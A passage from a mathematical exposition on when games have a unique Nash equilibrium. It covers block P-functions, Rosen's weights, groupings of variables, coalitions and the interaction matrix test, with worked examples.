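T1 = w1² + w2² + c·w1w4 and T2 = w3² + w4² + e·w2w3.

If K has an interior, F is a block P-function exactly when no non-zero w makes both T1 and T2 zero or negative.

Suppose some non-zero w does. If w1 were zero, T1 would equal w2², so w2 would also be zero. T2 would then equal w3² + w4², so w3 and w4 would be zero too, which contradicts the assumption that w is non-zero. The same reasoning rules out w3 = 0.

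Since w1² + w2² is at least 2|w1w2|, the condition T1 ≤ 0 gives 2|w1w2| ≤ |c||w1w4|. Dividing by |w1| gives 2|w2| ≤ |c||w4|. Similarly, T2 ≤ 0 gives 2|w4| ≤ |e||w2|. Together these give 4|w2| ≤ |ce||w2|. If w2 were zero, w4 would be too, and T1 would equal w1², which is positive. So w2 is not zero, and |ce| is at least 4.

Conversely, suppose that |ce| ≥ 4. Let w1 = w2 = 1, and let w3 and w4 both have absolute value b, with signs that make the cross terms negative. Then

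T1 = 2 − |c|b and T2 = 2b² − |e|b.

Both are zero or negative when b lies between 2/|c| and |e|/2, and such a b exists because |ce| ≥ 4.

The game is therefore block P exactly when |ce| < 4. Scutari and colleagues note that the plain and uniform block P conditions are equivalent for maps of the form F(x) = Ax + a. So if |ce| < 4, the game has exactly one equilibrium on every product of non-empty closed convex sets.

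The sign of ce affects only which strategy sets allow multiple equilibria. With c = 4 and e = −4, the game has one equilibrium if both players' strategies are restricted to the main diagonal. If player 1's strategies are instead restricted to the other diagonal, where x2 = −x1, the best responses are the same as at the start of this section and there are three equilibria.

The same limit of 4 applies to Rosen's weights because, with two players and quadratic costs, the block condition holds exactly when suitable weights exist. By a theorem Dines proved in 1941, the pairs (T1, T2) fill a convex cone in the plane as w varies. If the block condition holds, this cone shares only the origin with the quadrant where neither number is positive. A line through the origin can then separate the cone from that quadrant, and the coefficients of a suitable line are the weights.

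### The three-player cycle in the plane

With three players, the two conditions differ. When each player in the three-player cycle chooses a single number, F is a block P-function, but no weights satisfy the other condition.

Now suppose each player chooses a point in the plane, with cost ½‖x^i‖² + 4⟨x^i, x^(i+1)⟩. The gradient map is still F^i = x^i + 4x^(i+1). The first and second coordinates do not interact, so the Jacobian consists of two copies of the earlier P-matrix. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium on every closed box.

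The block condition fails, however. Let u1, u2 and u3 be vectors of length one at 120 degrees to each other, so that the inner product of any two is −½. Compare the point (u1, u2, u3) with the origin. Player i's inner product is

⟨u_i + 4u_(i+1), u_i⟩ = 1 − 4 · ½ = −1,

so all three players have a negative one.

This cannot happen on a line, because player i's product is negative only if x^i and x^(i+1) have opposite signs, and three numbers in a cycle cannot each have the opposite sign to the next. But in the plane, three directions can all be at obtuse angles to each other.

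This leads to several equilibria if each player i is restricted to the segment from −u_i to u_i. With x^i = s_i·u_i, player i's cost becomes ½s_i² − 2s_i·s_(i+1), so the best response is 2s_(i+1), cut off at −1 and 1. The equilibria are the points where s_1, s_2 and s_3 are all 0, all 1 or all −1. There is still more than one equilibrium if the segments are widened into rectangles of length 2 and width at most about 0.57. The three rectangles point in different directions, so K is not a box in the original coordinates.

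Even when the block condition fails, the equilibrium can still be unique for some strategy sets. If each player chooses from the disc of radius 1 around the origin, each player's best response points directly away from the next player's strategy. Three directions in a cycle cannot each be the opposite of the next, so the origin is the only equilibrium.

If the cross-effect is k ≥ 0 instead of 4, the inner product at the 120-degree point is 1 − k/2, so in the plane the block condition fails once k reaches 2. Rosen's weights stop working at the same value. On the line, the block condition holds for every k.

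### A condition between plain and uniform

The uniform condition is stronger than existence requires. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 choose numbers x1 and x2 to minimize ½x1² + x1x2³ and ½x2², respectively. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 chooses the available number nearest to zero, and player 1 has a single best response to that choice. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium when each player chooses from a closed interval, bounded or not.

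Yet F = (x1 + x2³, x2) is not a uniform P-function on the whole plane. If player 2 must choose at least 10, the equilibrium is (−1000, 10). At the feasible point (−1331, 11), F is (0, 11), which has length 11, but the equilibrium is about 331 away. Raising player 2's lower limit makes the ratio of this distance to the length of F as large as we like, so no single η satisfies the distance bound for all these sets.

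Konnov and Volotskaya (2002), in *Mixed Variational Inequalities and Economic Equilibrium Problems*, use a condition that does cover this game. F is a strict P-function if, for some γ > 0, the map F(x) − γx is still a P-function. In the example, γ = ½ gives (½x1 + x2³, ½x2), which is a P-function because the second product is positive if x2 changes, and the first is positive if only x1 changes. They show that a strict P-function gives exactly one solution on a closed box, and note that every uniform P-function is strict but not every strict P-function is uniform.

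Their result concerns single coordinates. Allevi, Gnudi and Konnov (2007) extended such conditions to blocks that "need not be real lines" in *Partitionable variational inequalities with multi-valued mappings*. Their *Regularization of Non-Monotone Multi-valued Variational Inequalities with Applications to Partitionable Problems* restates the results for product sets and allows F to take several values at a point, as it does when cost functions have corners. The variational inequality has at most one solution when F is a block P-function. It has exactly one, even on an unbounded set, when F is a strict block P-function, meaning that F(x) − γx is still a block P-function for some γ > 0.

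For single-valued F, the truncation argument proves existence in the strict case too, with one change. Let a be the centre of the truncation, and suppose that the truncated solutions x run off to infinity as R grows. For some sequence of values of R, each player's strategy either stays bounded or goes to infinity. Let y agree with x for the players who stay bounded, and with a for the others. Strictness gives a player i, one of those who go to infinity, for whom

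⟨F^i(x) − F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩ > γ‖x^i − y^i‖².

Since y^i is in the truncated set, ⟨F^i(x), x^i − y^i⟩ ≤ 0 as before, and so ‖x^i − y^i‖ < ‖F^i(y)‖/γ. The points y stay in a bounded region, so F^i(y) stays bounded and x^i cannot go to infinity. The truncated solutions therefore stay bounded, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. However, the argument no longer gives the simple bound on the distance between the equilibrium and a given point.

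#### Games on the borderline

The strict inequality in the block P condition matters for games that only just fail it. F is a block P0-function if, for any two different points, some player whose strategy differs between them has an inner product of at least zero. The four-variable game with c = 8 and e = 0.5, where |ce| is exactly 4, meets this weaker condition. On the diagonals, every point with t = −s/4 is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not unique.

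Suppose we add ½ε‖x^i‖² to each player's cost, for some small ε > 0. This adds εx to F, so the player whose inner product was at least zero now has an inner product of at least ε‖x^i − y^i‖². The new map is therefore a strict block P-function, and the changed game has exactly one equilibrium on every product of closed convex sets. In the example, that equilibrium is the origin. The new map need not be a uniform block P-function, and Konnov and Volotskaya give this as a reason for developing the theory with the strict condition.

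Allevi and colleagues prove that, as ε shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the changed games have limit points, and that every limit point solves the original problem. Their theorem covers all bounded sets. On unbounded sets, it requires that from any point far enough out, some move back into a fixed bounded region does not make an acute angle with F. For boxes, Konnov, Mazurkevich and Ali (2005), in *On a Regularization Method for Variational Inequalities with P0 Mappings*, give conditions under which adding the extra term to only some of the coordinates is enough, which keeps the changed problem closer to the original.

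Sometimes the players' costs already contain a term that has the same effect. Konnov and Volotskaya consider a P0-function on a box and add a convex cost for each coordinate. These costs may have corners, which can arise when a firm switches from one production technology to another. If all the added costs are strictly convex, there is at most one solution, and if they are strongly convex, there is exactly one.

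Allevi and colleagues apply the block version to a market in which some blocks contain several players. Each firm sells one of m products, and the price of product k depends on the total supply of products 1 to k. Firms that sell the same product may share a limit on its total supply, except for product 1. Each seller of product 1 is therefore its own block, while the sellers of each later product together form one block.

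F is a block P0-function if production costs are convex, prices do not rise as supply grows, the price of product 1 is concave in supply, and the other prices are linear. For example, suppose two supply plans agree on product 1, and consider the first product on which they differ. The supplies of all earlier products are the same, so any difference in this product's price comes from its own supply. A larger supply cannot raise the price, so the block's inner product is at least zero. Adding the ε term then gives a unique solution. Since the firms in a block may share a limit, this solution is a variational equilibrium, and the game may have other generalised Nash equilibria.

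## How does the grouping of the variables change the condition?

Strict monotonicity, the block P condition and the P condition are one definition applied to different groupings of the variables. Divide the coordinates into groups, and let x_g and F_g be the parts of x and F that belong to group g. The map F is P for the grouping if, for any two different points x and y in K, some group g satisfies

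⟨F_g(x) − F_g(y), x_g − y_g⟩ > 0.

Hershkowitz and Mashal define this property for matrices in *P^α-Matrices and Lyapunov Scalar Stability*, where α denotes the grouping. Allevi and colleagues use it for maps. When each group is a symmetric matrix, it is called the Cartesian P-property, as in *Cartesian P-property and its applications to the semidefinite linear complementarity problem* (2006).

| Groups | Condition on F | Sets on which it gives uniqueness | Four-variable game passes for |
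|---|---|---|---|
| one group in all | strict monotonicity | any convex set | c and e both between −2 and 2 |
| one per player | block P | product of convex sets | ce between −4 and 4 |
| one per coordinate | P | box | every c and e |

The last column assumes that K has a nonempty interior. Splitting any group weakens the condition, for the same reason that every block P-function is a P-function.

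### The constants

The uniform conditions follow from one another in the same order, but the constants shrink. If F is strongly monotone with constant α, the N players' inner products add up to at least α‖x − y‖². The largest of N numbers is at least their average, so F is a uniform block P-function with constant α/N. If F is a uniform block P-function with constant η and no player has more than n coordinates, averaging over one player's coordinates in the same way shows that F is a uniform P-function with constant η/n.

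The map F(x) = x shows that neither divisor can be smaller. It is strongly monotone with constant 1. If N players have n coordinates each and every coordinate changes by 1, the squared distance is Nn. Each player's inner product is n, or 1/N of the squared distance, and each coordinate's product is 1, or 1/(Nn) of it.

Parise and Ozdaglar state the chain of implications without constants. Arefizadeh and Nedić state that strong monotonicity with constant μ gives the coordinate inequality with the same μ, which this example contradicts. The error does not affect existence or uniqueness, since both need only some positive constant. But the bound ‖F(y)‖/η on the distance from a feasible point y to the equilibrium depends on the constant. If F is strongly monotone, using α directly is better, because deriving the bound from the block condition makes it N times larger.

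### Which grouping to use

A finer grouping requires a weaker condition on F but a stronger one on the strategy sets. The uniqueness proof swaps one group at a time between two solutions, so K must be a product over the groups. The best choice is therefore the finest grouping for which K is still a product.

There is always exactly one such grouping. Suppose K is a product for two groupings, and take a group S from one and a group T from the other. Let x and y be points of K. Replacing the S coordinates of x by those of y gives a point z of K. Replacing the T coordinates of x by those of z gives a point of K that agrees with y where S and T overlap and with x everywhere else. So we can replace the coordinates in the overlap alone, and K is also a product over the overlaps.

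The finest grouping can differ from player to player. If one player has box constraints and another has a budget constraint, each of the first player's coordinates can form its own group, while the second player's coordinates stay together. A player with one budget for weekdays and another for weekends has two groups.

In the four-variable game, one box is enough. Let player 1 choose from a box and player 2 from any closed convex set. The groups are x1, x2 and the pair (y1, y2), and their inner products are

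w1² + c·w1w4, w2² and w3² + w4² + e·w2w3.

If none of the three terms is positive, the middle one gives w2 = 0. The last then gives w3 = w4 = 0, and the one for x1 gives w1 = 0. So the equilibrium is unique for every c and e. Player 1 can set x2 to the available value nearest zero without limiting the choice of x1. That fixes player 2's best response, which then fixes x1. When both players have budgets, the equilibrium may not be unique.

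### What failure of the condition means

The uniqueness theorems have a converse. Suppose that K is a product over the groups and that F is not P for the grouping. Then there are two different points x and y in K with

⟨F_g(x) − F_g(y), x_g − y_g⟩ ≤ 0 for every group g.

Let S be the product of the segments from x_g to y_g, one for each group g, and let G(z) = F(z) − F(x). Since G(x) = 0, the point x solves VI(S, G).

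So does y. Any point z of S has z_g − y_g = t_g(x_g − y_g) for some t_g between 0 and 1, and therefore

⟨G(y), z − y⟩ = −Σ t_g⟨F_g(x) − F_g(y), x_g − y_g⟩ ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the groups.

In a game, subtracting F(x) means subtracting a linear term from each player's cost, so the costs stay convex. If each group lies within one player's strategy, S is a product set and both solutions are Nash equilibria.

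Conversely, if F is P for the grouping, it remains P when linear terms are added to the costs and on every smaller set. So F is P for a grouping exactly when VI(S, F − a) has at most one solution for every constant vector a and every S in K that is a product of closed convex sets, one per group. With one group per player, this means that the game has at most one Nash equilibrium for every choice of added linear terms and individual budgets. With a single group, S can also be a constraint that the players share. F is therefore strictly monotone exactly when the game has at most one variational equilibrium for every convex constraint and every choice of added linear terms.

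One of Hershkowitz and Mashal's matrices gives a small example. Player 1 chooses (x1, x2) at cost x1² − x1x2 + ½x2² − x1y, and player 2 chooses y at cost 0.55y² − x2y. The gradient map is

F = (2x1 − x2 − y, x2 − x1, 1.1y − x2).

The Jacobian of F is a P-matrix, so the equilibrium is unique on every closed box. At (1, 1.3, 1.1), F is (−0.4, 0.3, −0.09). Between the origin and this point, the inner product of the change in a player's strategy and the change in that player's part of F is −0.4 + 0.39 = −0.01 for player 1 and −0.099 for player 2. Both are negative, so F is not a P-function when the variables are grouped by player. Suppose player 1 chooses from the segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1.3), and player 2 from the interval between 0 and 1.1. Neither player gains by moving from the origin. At (1, 1.3, 1.1), both players would gain by moving further from the origin, but their strategy sets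 end there, so both points are equilibria.

A second solution can also exist when the strategy sets are thicker than segments. If F is continuous and the inner product is strictly negative for every group that moves, the player who controls each such group strictly prefers the end of the segment at y. This is still true after we widen the segments into thin cylinders, so a second solution remains near y.

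The converse is about a family of games. If the condition fails, some choice of linear terms and strategy sets gives two equilibria, but a particular game in the family may still have only one, as the planar three-player cycle does on discs.

### Changing the variables within a group

The same player can often describe a strategy in several ways, for example by the hours spent on each of two activities or by the total and the difference. The block condition gives the same answer for all of them. Let x^i = B^i u^i, where B^i is an invertible matrix and u^i is the new description. By the chain rule, player i's gradient in the new variables is the transpose of B^i times F^i. For two strategies u^i and v^i that correspond to x^i and y^i, player i's inner product is

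⟨(B^i)ᵀ(F^i(x) − F^i(y)), u^i − v^i⟩ = ⟨F^i(x) − F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩.

A block P function remains block P when the variables within each block are rotated, stretched or skewed. The constant η can change, because stretching and skewing change distances. If no transformation B^i shrinks a vector to less than s times its length, the new constant is at least ηs².

The argument works for any grouping, as long as the change of coordinates does not mix groups. When each coordinate is its own group, the argument allows only a change of units. In the four-variable game, rotating each player's axes by 45 degrees halves the cross-effects between the main diagonals to c/2 and e/2, which gives the minor 1 − ce/4.

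Whether a set is a box also depends on the axes. A diamond, |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1, becomes a square after the rotation, so if both players' strategy sets were diamonds, the coordinate condition in the new axes would be enough for uniqueness. In this game, however, that condition requires |ce| < 4, as the block condition does, so it covers no additional cases.

### More dimensions and Rosen's weights

Allevi and colleagues note that, for any grouping, the P condition is equivalent to the existence of positive weights that may change with the pair of points compared, whereas Rosen's condition requires the same weights for every pair. A theorem about matrices shows how much stronger Rosen's requirement is.

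Suppose that every player chooses a vector with d entries, and that

F^i = a_i1·x^1 + … + a_iN·x^N.

One N-by-N matrix A then describes the coupling in every coordinate, as in the three-player cycle. Let w^i be the change in player i's strategy, and let H be the matrix of inner products ⟨w^i, w^j⟩. Player i's inner product is the sum of a_ij⟨w^i, w^j⟩ over j, which is the i-th diagonal entry of AH.

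H is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that ⟨v, Hv⟩ ≥ 0 for every v, and its rank is at most d. Conversely, every such matrix comes from some vectors w^i with d entries. So F is a block P-function exactly when AH has a positive diagonal entry for every non-zero positive semidefinite H of rank at most d. When d = 1, this condition holds exactly when A is a P-matrix. As d grows, the condition covers more matrices H and becomes harder to meet. Once d reaches N, it covers every non-zero positive semidefinite H.

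Barker, Berman and Plemmons (1977), in *Positive Diagonal Solutions to the Lyapunov Equations*, proved that the condition for all H is equivalent to A being diagonally stable, which means that AD + DAᵀ is positive definite for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. Multiplying by the inverse of D on both sides turns this into Rosen's condition, with weights equal to the reciprocals of D's entries. (They write HA instead of AH, which makes no difference because A is diagonally stable exactly when its transpose is.)

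One direction is immediate, because Rosen's weights make the weighted sum of the diagonal entries of AH positive for every non-zero H.

For the other direction, suppose that no weights exist. As R ranges over the diagonal matrices with non-negative entries r_i, the matrices RA + AᵀR form a convex cone that contains no positive definite matrix, so a hyperplane separates the cone from the positive definite matrices. Its normal is a non-zero positive semidefinite matrix H for which the trace of H(RA + AᵀR) is never positive. That trace is twice the sum of r_i(AH)_ii. Since the r_i can be any non-negative numbers, no diagonal entry of AH is positive.

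So if every player has at least N coordinates, the block condition and Rosen's condition coincide in these games. Fewer coordinates may be enough. Suppose that H has rank r and no diagonal entry of AH is positive. We can write H as VVᵀ, where V has r columns, and replace it with V(I + tM)Vᵀ for a symmetric r-by-r matrix M. If the number of free entries in M, r(r + 1)/2, exceeds N + 1, we can choose a non-zero M that has trace zero and leaves all N diagonal entries of AH unchanged. Because M has trace zero, increasing t from zero until I + tM first becomes singular gives a non-zero matrix of lower rank. With three or four players, we can repeat this until the rank is at most 2, so the two conditions already coincide when each player has two coordinates. This is why both fail at the same cross-effect, 2, in the planar three-player cycle.

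Barker and colleagues give a borderline example, the P-matrix with rows (3, 4, 2), (2, 3, 4) and (4, 2, 3). If three players with this coupling each choose a single number from an interval, the equilibrium is unique. If they choose vectors in the plane instead, the block condition fails, because changes of length one in the three players' strategies, at 120 degrees to each other, give every player an inner product of 3 − ½(4 + 2) = 0. If each player can move only along a different one of these three directions, every point where all three move equally far is an equilibrium.

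For some kinds of matrix, extra dimensions do not make the condition harder to satisfy, because every P-matrix of that kind is diagonally stable. Barker and colleagues list 2-by-2 matrices, triangular matrices and matrices with no positive entries off the diagonal. In a game, these correspond to two players, to players who are each affected only by those earlier in some order, and to players who each want to do more when the others do more. This requires the coordinates to share one coupling matrix; the three-variable game above also has no positive cross-effects, yet it fails the block condition. For matrices in general, Shorten, Mason and King (2009), in *An alternative proof of the Barker, Berman, Plemmons (BBP) result*, observe that easily checked algebraic conditions for diagonal stability are known only in very low dimensions.

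#### Playing several copies at once

Hershkowitz and Mashal extend the theorem to any grouping, with one weight per group. For a game with quadratic costs, their result can be stated in terms of several separate copies of the game played at once. Each player's strategies in all the copies form one long vector, so a player's inner product is the sum of that player's inner products in the copies. Rosen's weights exist for the original game exactly when the combined game satisfies the block condition for every number of copies.

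For instance, three firms that affect each other in a cycle have only one equilibrium if they compete in a single market and each chooses one number from an interval. They may have several equilibria if they compete in two identical markets and each firm has one budget for both, even though what happens in one market doesn't change the costs in the other.

#### Vector strategies without weights

Extra coordinates do not always force the two conditions together. Take the three-player cycle with cross-effect 4, where each player chooses a number x^i, and give each player a second number v^i that costs ½(v^i)² and affects nobody else. If x^i changes by w_i and v^i by q_i, player i's inner product is

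w_i² + 4w_iw_(i+1) + q_i².

If some w_i is not zero, the P-matrix property of the original cycle makes w_i² + 4w_iw_(i+1) positive for some player, and adding q_i² keeps it positive. If every w_i is zero, any player whose q_i is not zero has a positive inner product. So F is a block P-function, and the equilibrium is unique even if a budget links x^i to v^i. But no weights exist, because they would also have to work when only the x^i change, and no weights work in that case.

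The second coordinate need not be completely separate. With quadratic costs, if the cross-effects between the old and new coordinates are small enough, the block condition still holds and still no weights satisfy Rosen's condition.

### Merging players

When players form a coalition, their strategies become one group and their costs also change. Grouping the strategies without changing the costs makes the condition stricter. This happens when players come to share a constraint but keep their own costs, and the result then concerns variational equilibria.

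A real merger also changes F. In *On Uniqueness of Coalitional Equilibria*, Finus, von Mouche and Rundshagen treat a coalition as a single player who chooses all its members' strategies and maximises the sum of their payoffs. F then includes the effects of each member's strategy on the other members' payoffs, which it did not before the merger. They point out that the summed payoff may not be concave even if each member's payoff is concave in each variable separately.

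A merger can therefore destroy uniqueness. In the four-variable game with c = e = 1.5, F is strongly monotone. If the players merge, they minimise

½(x1² + x2² + y1² + y2²) + 1.5x1y2 + 1.5y1x2.

With all strategies between −1 and 1, the optimal plans have x1 and y2 at opposite ends of the interval, and y1 and x2 at opposite ends too. There are therefore four optimal plans, whereas there was only one equilibrium.

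Merging the players can also replace several equilibria with a single optimum. Suppose we add 4y² to the first player's cost and 4x² to the second's in the earlier potential game, where the costs were ½x² + 2xy and ½y² + 2xy. Each added term depends only on the other player's variable, so F and the three equilibria stay the same. After a merger, the total cost is 4.5x² + 4.5y² + 4xy, which is strictly convex, and only (0, 0) is optimal.

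A unique equilibrium after every possible merger matters in models of coalition formation. Players first decide which coalition to join, and the coalitions then play against each other. To compare memberships, a player needs to know the outcome of the second stage under each one. Finus and colleagues note that existing models usually assume that the second stage has a unique equilibrium or verify it in a simple example.

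Their own theorem covers, among other cases, firms that sell the same good under individual capacity limits. If production costs are smooth and strictly convex, and the price is a smooth, concave and non-increasing function of total output, every way of dividing the firms into coalitions gives exactly one equilibrium.

The proof compares output totals instead of inner products. A firm's contribution to its coalition's marginal profit falls with its own output, its coalition's output and total output. Of any two equilibria, one has at least as much total output as the other. If some coalition produced more in that equilibrium, each member's marginal profit at any given output would be no higher there, so no member would produce more, which is a contradiction. Since no coalition produces more there and total output is no lower, every coalition produces the same in both equilibria. Strict convexity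 of the costs then fixes each member's output.

Without strict convexity, only the totals are certain to be unique. If the two firms in the earlier market merge, their joint profit depends only on total output, which is 6 at the optimum. Any split of the 6 units between them gives the same profit.

This argument adjusts each firm's output separately, so it does not allow the members of a coalition to share a capacity limit. With linear demand, monotonicity does. Suppose that the price falls by 1 for each extra unit. Let W_C be the change in coalition C's output between two points and W the change in total output. The coalitions' inner products then add up to

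W² + Σ W_C² + a contribution from production costs,

where the sum runs over the coalitions. The last part is positive whenever any output changes, if production costs are strictly convex. F is then strictly monotone for every division into coalitions, and there is at most one equilibrium even when each coalition has a joint limit on what its members produce.

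## How can the block condition be checked from second derivatives?

The definition of a block P-function compares every pair of points, so checking it directly is rarely practical. Scutari and colleagues give a test that condenses the second derivatives of the cost functions into an N-by-N matrix, however many coordinates each player has. Any game that passes has exactly one equilibrium. The test takes little computation, but many games with a unique equilibrium fail it.

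### The interaction matrix

Let A_ij(x) be the block of the Jacobian of F with player i's rows and player j's columns. The diagonal block A_ii contains the second derivatives of J^i in player i's own strategy, and its smallest eigenvalue is the smallest curvature of J^i over all directions in that strategy. An off-diagonal block A_ij describes how player i's gradient changes when player j's strategy changes. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can scale the length of a vector.

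Two kinds of number summarise these blocks over the whole of K:

- α_i is the lowest value that the smallest eigenvalue of A_ii(x) takes on K.
- β_ij is the highest value that the norm of A_ij(x) takes on K, and it must be finite.

The interaction matrix Υ (upsilon) has the α_i on its diagonal and −β_ij in row i and column j for i ≠ j. If Υ is a P-matrix, then F is a uniform block P-function on K.

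In the four-variable game, each player's own second derivatives form the identity matrix, so both α_i are 1. The block A_12 has c as its only non-zero entry, and A_21 has e, so their norms are |c| and |e|. Υ therefore has rows (1, −|c|) and (−|e|, 1). Its principal minors are 1, 1 and 1 − |ce|, so the game passes the check exactly when |ce| < 1.

### Why the test works

Take two points x and y of K, and let w^i = x^i − y^i. As t goes from 0 to 1, the number ⟨F^i(y + t(x − y)), w^i⟩ changes by exactly player i's inner product in the block condition. By the mean value theorem, this change equals the derivative at some point z_i on the segment:

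⟨F^i(x) − F^i(y), w^i⟩ = Σ_j ⟨w^i, A_ij(z_i)w^j⟩.

The term with j = i is at least α_i‖w^i‖². Each of the others is at least −β_ij‖w^i‖‖w^j‖. Let ℓ be the vector of the lengths ‖w^1‖, …, ‖w^N‖. Then

⟨F^i(x) − F^i(y), w^i⟩ ≥ ℓ_i(Υℓ)_i.

The point z_i may differ from player to player, but this does not affect the argument, because the bounds α_i and β_ij hold at every point of K.

If Υ is a P-matrix, the largest of the products ℓ_i(Υℓ)_i is at least η‖ℓ‖² for some η > 0, as in the proof for linear complementarity problems. Since ‖ℓ‖ = ‖x − y‖, F is a uniform block P-function with constant η.

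Scutari and colleagues also give a formula for a lower bound on the constant η, but it can be far too low. For c = 6 and e = 0.1, the largest η obtainable from Υ is about 0.0104, while the formula gives about 0.00015. Using the formula's value makes the bound ‖F(y)‖/η on the distance from a feasible point y to the equilibrium about seventy times as large.

If Υ is positive definite, which is a stronger condition than being a P-matrix, then adding the players' inequalities shows that F is strongly monotone, with the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of Υ as the constant.

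A P-matrix has positive diagonal entries, so every α_i must be positive, which makes each player's cost strongly convex in that player's own strategy. Arefizadeh and Nedić point out that every solution of the variational inequality is then a Nash equilibrium, so the modeller does not have to check convexity separately. The requirement also excludes some harmless games. The cost ¼x⁴ has zero second derivative at x = 0, so a game where a player has this cost fails the condition if zero is feasible, even if the players do not affect each other.

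### The spectral radius and weighted sums

Suppose every α_i is positive, and let Γ be the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and β_ij/α_i elsewhere. Scutari and colleagues note that Υ is a P-matrix exactly when the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

Dividing each row i of Υ by α_i gives I − Γ without changing the sign of any principal minor. The entries of Γ are non-negative, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem the spectral radius ρ of Γ is an eigenvalue with a non-negative eigenvector v. If ρ ≥ 1, every product v_i((I − Γ)v)_i equals (1 − ρ)v_i², which is never positive, so I − Γ is not a P-matrix. If ρ < 1, the principal submatrices of Γ also have spectral radii below 1. Every real eigenvalue of a principal submatrix of I − Γ is then positive, so all the principal minors are positive and I − Γ is a P-matrix.

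The entry β_ij/α_i is an upper bound on how far player i's best response moves when player j moves by one unit. If the spectral radius is below 1, the effects of a chain of such reactions shrink to zero, so players who keep playing best responses converge to the equilibrium in these games.

Scutari and colleagues also give two sufficient conditions that require no eigenvalues. Υ is a P-matrix if there are positive numbers u_1, …, u_N with

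Σ_(j≠i) β_ij u_j < α_i u_i for every player i,

or positive numbers v_1, …, v_N with

Σ_(i≠j) β_ij v_i < α_j v_j for every player j.

The first condition limits the total effect of the other players on each player, and the second limits each player's total effect on the others. If the same numbers satisfy both, Υ is positive definite.

If u and v are chosen well, neither condition is stricter than the original test. When the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, the inverse of I − Γ is the sum I + Γ + Γ² + …, which has no negative entries. The equation Υu = (1, …, 1) then has a solution with all entries positive, and this u satisfies the first condition. Solving the same equation with the transpose of Υ gives v. The test therefore only requires solving one system of N linear equations and checking that every entry of the solution is positive. In the four-variable game, the solution is u = (17.5,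 2.75) when c = 6 and e = 0.1, so the game passes, and u = (−2, −2) when c = e = 1.5, so it fails.

### What the test misses

Neither the test nor monotonicity implies the other. With c = e = 1.5, the four-variable game is strongly monotone with constant 0.25 but fails the test, because |ce| is 2.25. With c = 6 and e = 0.1, the game passes the test, because |ce| is 0.6, but if K has an interior it is not even monotone, because c exceeds 2.

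One reason the test can reject a well-behaved game is that it uses norms, which discard the signs of the derivatives. Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with ten players who each choose a number, where F^i is x^i plus half the sum of the other players' strategies. Effort by one player discourages the rest, and F is strongly monotone with constant ½. If the sign of the interaction is reversed, so that effort by one player encourages the rest, and strategies range from 0 to 1, then everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both equilibria. The test must reject this second game because its equilibrium is not unique, so it must also reject the first, which has the same interaction matrix.

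In the four-variable game, the exact block condition is |ce| < 4. It depends only on the size of ce, so signs do not explain the gap there. The gap arises because the norms do not record the directions of the effects. Player 1 receives the full cross-effect c only when moving along x1 and exerts the full cross-effect e only when moving along x2, so no single move does both. In the worst case, each player moves at 45 degrees, which halves both cross-effects and makes their product ce/4 rather than ce.

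The test can also reject a game whose F is a P-function, because it can combine extreme values from different points. Suppose two players each choose a number and F^i = g(x^i + ½x^j), where the slope of g varies between 1 and 3. The least own curvature is 1 and the greatest cross-effect is 1.5, so the game fails the test. But F^i rises exactly when x^i + ½x^j rises, and the matrix with rows (1, ½) and (½, 1) is a P-matrix, so F is a P-function.

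#### Changing the units first

Some failures of the test on Υ disappear after a change of variables, because Υ depends on the choice of variables and the block condition does not. Scutari and colleagues allow any invertible matrix C_i for each player, and compute α_i from C_iᵀA_iiC_i and β_ij from C_iᵀA_ijC_j.

For example, suppose each of two players has own curvature 1 in the first coordinate and 100 in the second, and the cross-effect between their second coordinates is 5. In the original variables, α_i = 1 and β_ij = 5, so the game fails the condition. Measuring the second coordinate in units a tenth as large reduces its curvature to 1 and the cross-effect to 0.05, and the game then passes easily.

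In the four-variable game, no change of variables raises the threshold above |ce| = 1. Each player's own curvature is already the same in all directions, and any stretching or skewing lowers α_1α_2 by at least as large a proportion as it lowers β_12β_21.

#### Why no better test uses the same numbers

If Υ is not a P-matrix, consider the game in which each player chooses a single number and

F^i = α_i x^i − Σ_(j≠i) β_ij x^j.

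The Jacobian of this F is Υ, so its interaction matrix is also Υ. Since F is not a P-function, the converse theorem in the previous section gives linear terms and intervals for which this game has at least two equilibria. A modeller who knows only the α_i and β_ij therefore cannot rule out a second equilibrium. Any sharper test has to use more information about the second derivatives.

### Every game that passes has Rosen's weights

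The block condition holds for some games in which no choice of Rosen's weights works, such as the three-player cycle with single-number strategies. These games always fail the interaction matrix test, because a game can pass it only if suitable weights exist.

The vectors u and v from the weighted sums provide them. Suppose that Υ is a P-matrix, so that Υu and Υᵀv have only positive entries, and let r_i = v_i/u_i. For a non-zero vector of lengths ℓ, write ℓ_i = u_iq_i. Then

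Σ r_iℓ_i(Υℓ)_i = Σ_(i,j) q_i(v_iΥ_ij u_j)q_j.

In the matrix with entries v_iΥ_ij u_j, the i-th row sums to v_i(Υu)_i and the i-th column to u_i(Υᵀv)_i, both of which are positive. Adding the matrix to its transpose gives a symmetric matrix with positive row sums and no positive entries off the diagonal. Each diagonal entry therefore exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row, so the symmetric matrix is positive definite and the sum above is positive.

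The inequality from the mean value theorem shows that player i's inner product is at least ℓ_i(Υℓ)_i. Multiplying by r_i and adding over the players shows that the weighted map (r_1F^1, …, r_NF^N) is strongly monotone. With c = 6 and e = 0.1, this method gives v = (2.75, 17.5), so r_2/r_1 is about 40. By the exact calculation for the four-variable game, any ratio between 9 and 400 works.

Parise and Ozdaglar use the same kind of weights, which they take from a 1977 theorem by Plemmons, to prove that continuous-time best-response adjustment converges. The result also explains why Sharma's automatic search for weights, which uses the same kind of summary as Υ, stopped at |ce| = 1.

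The converse is false, since weights can exist when Υ is not a P-matrix. In another of Parise and Ozdaglar's ten-player examples, F^i is x^i plus k_i times the sum of the other players' strategies, with k_i = 0.1 for nine players and 0.9 for the tenth. F is not monotone and Υ is not a P-matrix, but weighting each F^i by 1/k_i gives a map whose Jacobian is symmetric and positive definite, so the equilibrium is unique.

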